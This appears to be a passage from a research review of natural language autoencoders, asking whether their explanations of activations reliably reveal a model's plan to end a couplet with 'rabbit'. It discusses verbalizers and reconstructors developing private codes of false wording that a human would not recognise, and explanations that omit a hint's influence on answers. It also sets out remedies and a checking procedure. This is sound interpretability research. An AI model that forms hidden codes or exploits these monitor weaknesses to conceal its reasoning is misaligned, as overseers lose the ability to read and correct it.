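The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, using words in ways that a human reader wouldn't recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the form of the explanations but not their meaning. They shuffled the snippets, paraphrased the text, or translated it into French before giving it to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the code relied on exact wording or the order of the snippets, the FVE should have fallen much more. Removing contradictory claims or summarising the explanation in two or three sentences lowered the FVE considerably, but these changes also remove information.

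Paraphrasing or translating the text can fail to reveal a code made of false facts. Suppose a verbalizer falsely mentions a mirror whenever a story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor learns that the mirror indicates a lamp. A French translation would still mention the mirror, so the code would survive.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small NLAs trained on template stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. Dingeto then used a reconstructor that hadn't been trained with the verbalizer. Where codes had formed, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True statements kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

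Evidence from full-sized NLAs is mixed on whether a verbalizer and its reconstructor share private conventions. Denamganaï had the reconstructor for Gemma-3-12B read explanations from the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, and the reverse. The task was to tell a true description of a conversation from slightly altered versions. With Qwen's explanations, Qwen's own reconstructor did no better than Gemma's. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did about 12 percentage points better than Qwen's on the original descriptions but 18 points worse on paraphrased ones. Gemma's pair may share some private conventions, but these don't seem to be the main reason its explanations are unreliable.

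### When the explanation quotes the input

A verbalizer can also get a high score by repeating the input text. In the 12-position experiment by Bazzani and Mossing, the last 12 input tokens alone gave an FVE of 0.64, so a verbalizer could get most of the NLA's score without describing what the model was doing.

Explanations that quote the input reconstruct the activation well because the reconstructor is made from the early and middle layers of the target model. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it can compute much of what the target model computed from the same words, perhaps including a representation of "rabbit". The reconstructed activation could then contain the plan even though the explanation never mentioned one, so a good reconstruction wouldn't show that the verbalizer had found the plan.

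Standard NLAs quote much shorter stretches of the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an explanation under 500 tokens can't reproduce the longer contexts used in training. But a couplet is short enough to quote in full.

### Could the verbalizer guess the plan?

The verbalizer doesn't receive the prompt, but the activation at the line break probably encodes that the text is a couplet, that it mentions a carrot, and that the first line ends in "grab it". Because the verbalizer is a language model made from the target model, it may be able to infer the ending "rabbit" from these clues as easily as the target can. Its warm start also trained it to write about likely continuations. It could therefore predict "rabbit" before the target model had represented that word as the ending.

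A mention of "rabbit" is weaker evidence of a plan the more often the verbalizer would mention it without one. Suppose the verbalizer mentions "rabbit" 90% of the time when the model has planned that ending, and 70% of the time when the activation contains only the clues. If a plan was as likely as not beforehand, a mention raises its probability from 50% to only about 56%, since $0.9/(0.9+0.7) \approx 0.56$. If the verbalizer mentioned "rabbit" only 5% of the time without a plan, the probability would rise to about 95%.

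Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a verbalizer given a single activation is less able to make further inferences than a model that reads the full text. This is plausible when the clues are scattered through a long document, but it is less reassuring for a couplet, where two or three clues may be enough to support an inference.

Verbalizers can report some things that they couldn't guess from the text. Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 concepts to the activations of Qwen3-8B while it read unrelated documents, and checked whether the explanations mentioned the added concept. The explanations sometimes did, and more reliably when the NLA read a layer close to the one where the researchers had added the vector. Researchers could test reports of plans in a similar way, by changing the planned word inside the model without changing the prompt and checking whether the explanation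 changes to match.

### Do explanations add anything to the transcript?

Denamganaï tested whether explanations help a reader tell true statements from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote short true descriptions and then up to eight false versions of each, with one or two details changed. A judge read the NLA's explanation and chose the description that it supported. The score is

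$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

where $A$ is the average share of false versions that the true description beats, and $A_0$ is the same figure when the judge reads an explanation from a different conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, $A$ was 0.615 and $A_0$ was 0.563, a gain of only 12%. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was about 26%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained almost 100%.

The explanations were much better at showing which conversation they came from. When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, $A$ was 0.857 for Qwen. This fits the objection that NLAs identify an activation better than they describe it. But the missing details may not have been in the activation, since a general-purpose linear probe also recovered few of them. The near-perfect score for reading the conversation is also partly a result of the test's design, because Denamganaï kept only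 false versions that another judge had rejected after reading the conversation.

A second experiment looked at the model's own processing, which can't be determined from the transcript alone. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter after a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Running the same question without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe on the activation could partly predict this, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on one set of questions. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and judges gained at most 8% from reading them. The experiment used only one token position, so explanations at other positions might have mentioned the hint. Still, it shows that an NLA can leave out a cause even when a simple probe finds evidence of it in the same activation.

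Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a larger test on unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a function with parameters called "max" and "min" and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The task was to predict whether such an edit would substantially change the behaviour.

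Claude Opus 4.8 made these predictions from the transcript, either alone or with help from an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 test cases for Gemma, adding the NLA changed the AUROC by −0.012, which was not clearly different from zero. The result was similar for Qwen3-8B and when models from OpenAI or Google made the predictions. The NLA helped in some cases but misled the predictor in others.

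The explanations often mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When the edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases had explanations that explicitly stated the cause. An explanation that mentions "rabbit" and a coming rhyme may likewise not show whether one leads to the other.

The test gave the transcript an advantage, because every cause was something in the prompt that researchers could edit. An NLA might be more useful for a plan that leaves no trace in the text. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded interventions, because these would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to forecast. The result is therefore evidence against relying on NLA explanations alone, but not against using them to choose what to test.

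An NLA may add less than it appears to, even as a source of ideas. Karvonen and colleagues described the poetry behaviour to older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses about its cause. Planning ahead was among the first three in 8 of 10 attempts by Opus 4.1 and in all 10 by Opus 4.5. These models predate the NLA paper, but they might have learned about the earlier Haiku study, which would have made the question easier.

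### Attempts to make explanations more reliable

Training can reduce an NLA's false claims by rewarding true ones directly. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA for 500 ordinary steps, then for another 50 with an extra reward from Opus 4.8. To set this reward, Opus compared each explanation with the preceding text and with four sampled continuations. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The NLA got worse at reporting added concepts but showed no other meaningful loss.

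When the researchers used such a reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. One passage described an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained with the reward mentioned only an academic event related to Korean language or culture. When the researchers used the reward only briefly, the judge neither credited nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, so the reward doesn't directly make those claims more reliable. It can favour correct predictions of a rhyme, but a good guess is rewarded as much as a correct reading of the activation.

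Bazzani and Mossing also found that the best amount of training depends on the task. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, explanations became less useful for identifying a book's historical period, as they did for mathematical methods. Recovery of secret words, however, kept improving for most of the run. Someone who wants to detect plans should therefore decide when to stop training by testing on known plans instead of using the FVE.

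*Flow-NLA*, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, changes what the reconstructor has to do. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, and an explanation correctly rules out the two vertical options. The lowest expected error for a reconstruction of length 1 is

$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that remain possible. That average is zero both before and after the explanation, so an ordinary NLA gets no reward for this useful information. Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove the noise. If the copy lies between right and up, knowing that the activation is horizontal settles the matter. In tests on three models, Lek and colleagues kept much of the gain in usefulness while confabulation grew more slowly. Unsupported claims can still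 earn a reward if they help to predict the activation.

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, trains the target model instead of the NLA. It adds linear classifiers that must predict chosen facts from the model's activations, which makes those facts easier to decode. In the artificial stories, the text from new NLAs then gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no hidden codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the text gave the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time with RECAP and almost never without it.

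RECAP improved probes more than it improved explanations. When Dingeto edited explanations to make false claims score well on reconstruction, a separate probe could still tell true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP. But RECAP requires someone to choose the facts in advance, which gives up the main advantage of an NLA. It is also a problem for studying plans, because training a model to make a rhyme readable at the line break might create the early representation that researchers wanted to detect.

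### How to check a decoded plan

Suppose an NLA suggests that a model has planned to end the next line of a couplet with "rabbit". The evidence above supports a procedure like this:

1. Sample several explanations at the line break and read nearby positions. Keep themes that recur, and check the other claims against the prompt to see how unreliable the explanations are.
2. Ask another language model to guess the ending from the prompt alone. Collect couplets where its guess differs from what the target model writes, and count how often the explanations name the actual ending.
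3. Run the NLA on prose about the same subject that needs no rhyme. If "rabbit" appears just as often, the topic probably explains it.
4. Train a linear probe to predict the ending and test it on new couplets, with a probe on the words of the first line for comparison. If the activation does clearly better, the ending is decodable beyond what those words reveal.
5. Change only the statement about the ending and see whether the reconstruction moves, preferably with a second reconstructor that didn't train with the verbalizer. Šekrst and Geld recommend marking a statement as unverified if editing it has no effect.
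6. If the reconstruction does move, steer with the difference at the line break only. Use random vectors and edits from unrelated couplets as controls. A larger effect on the ending than the controls produce is evidence that the model causally uses the information.
7. Check whether the words before the ending also change to suit it. Use the regeneration test from the study of 23 open models, with the steering switched off. If the steered line leads to the new ending more often than an unsteered line does, the representation has helped to shape the words on the way there, as a plan should.

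If steering fails, the plan may still be at another layer or spread over several positions, so steps 5 and 6 are worth repeating with an NLA for a different layer before ruling the plan out.
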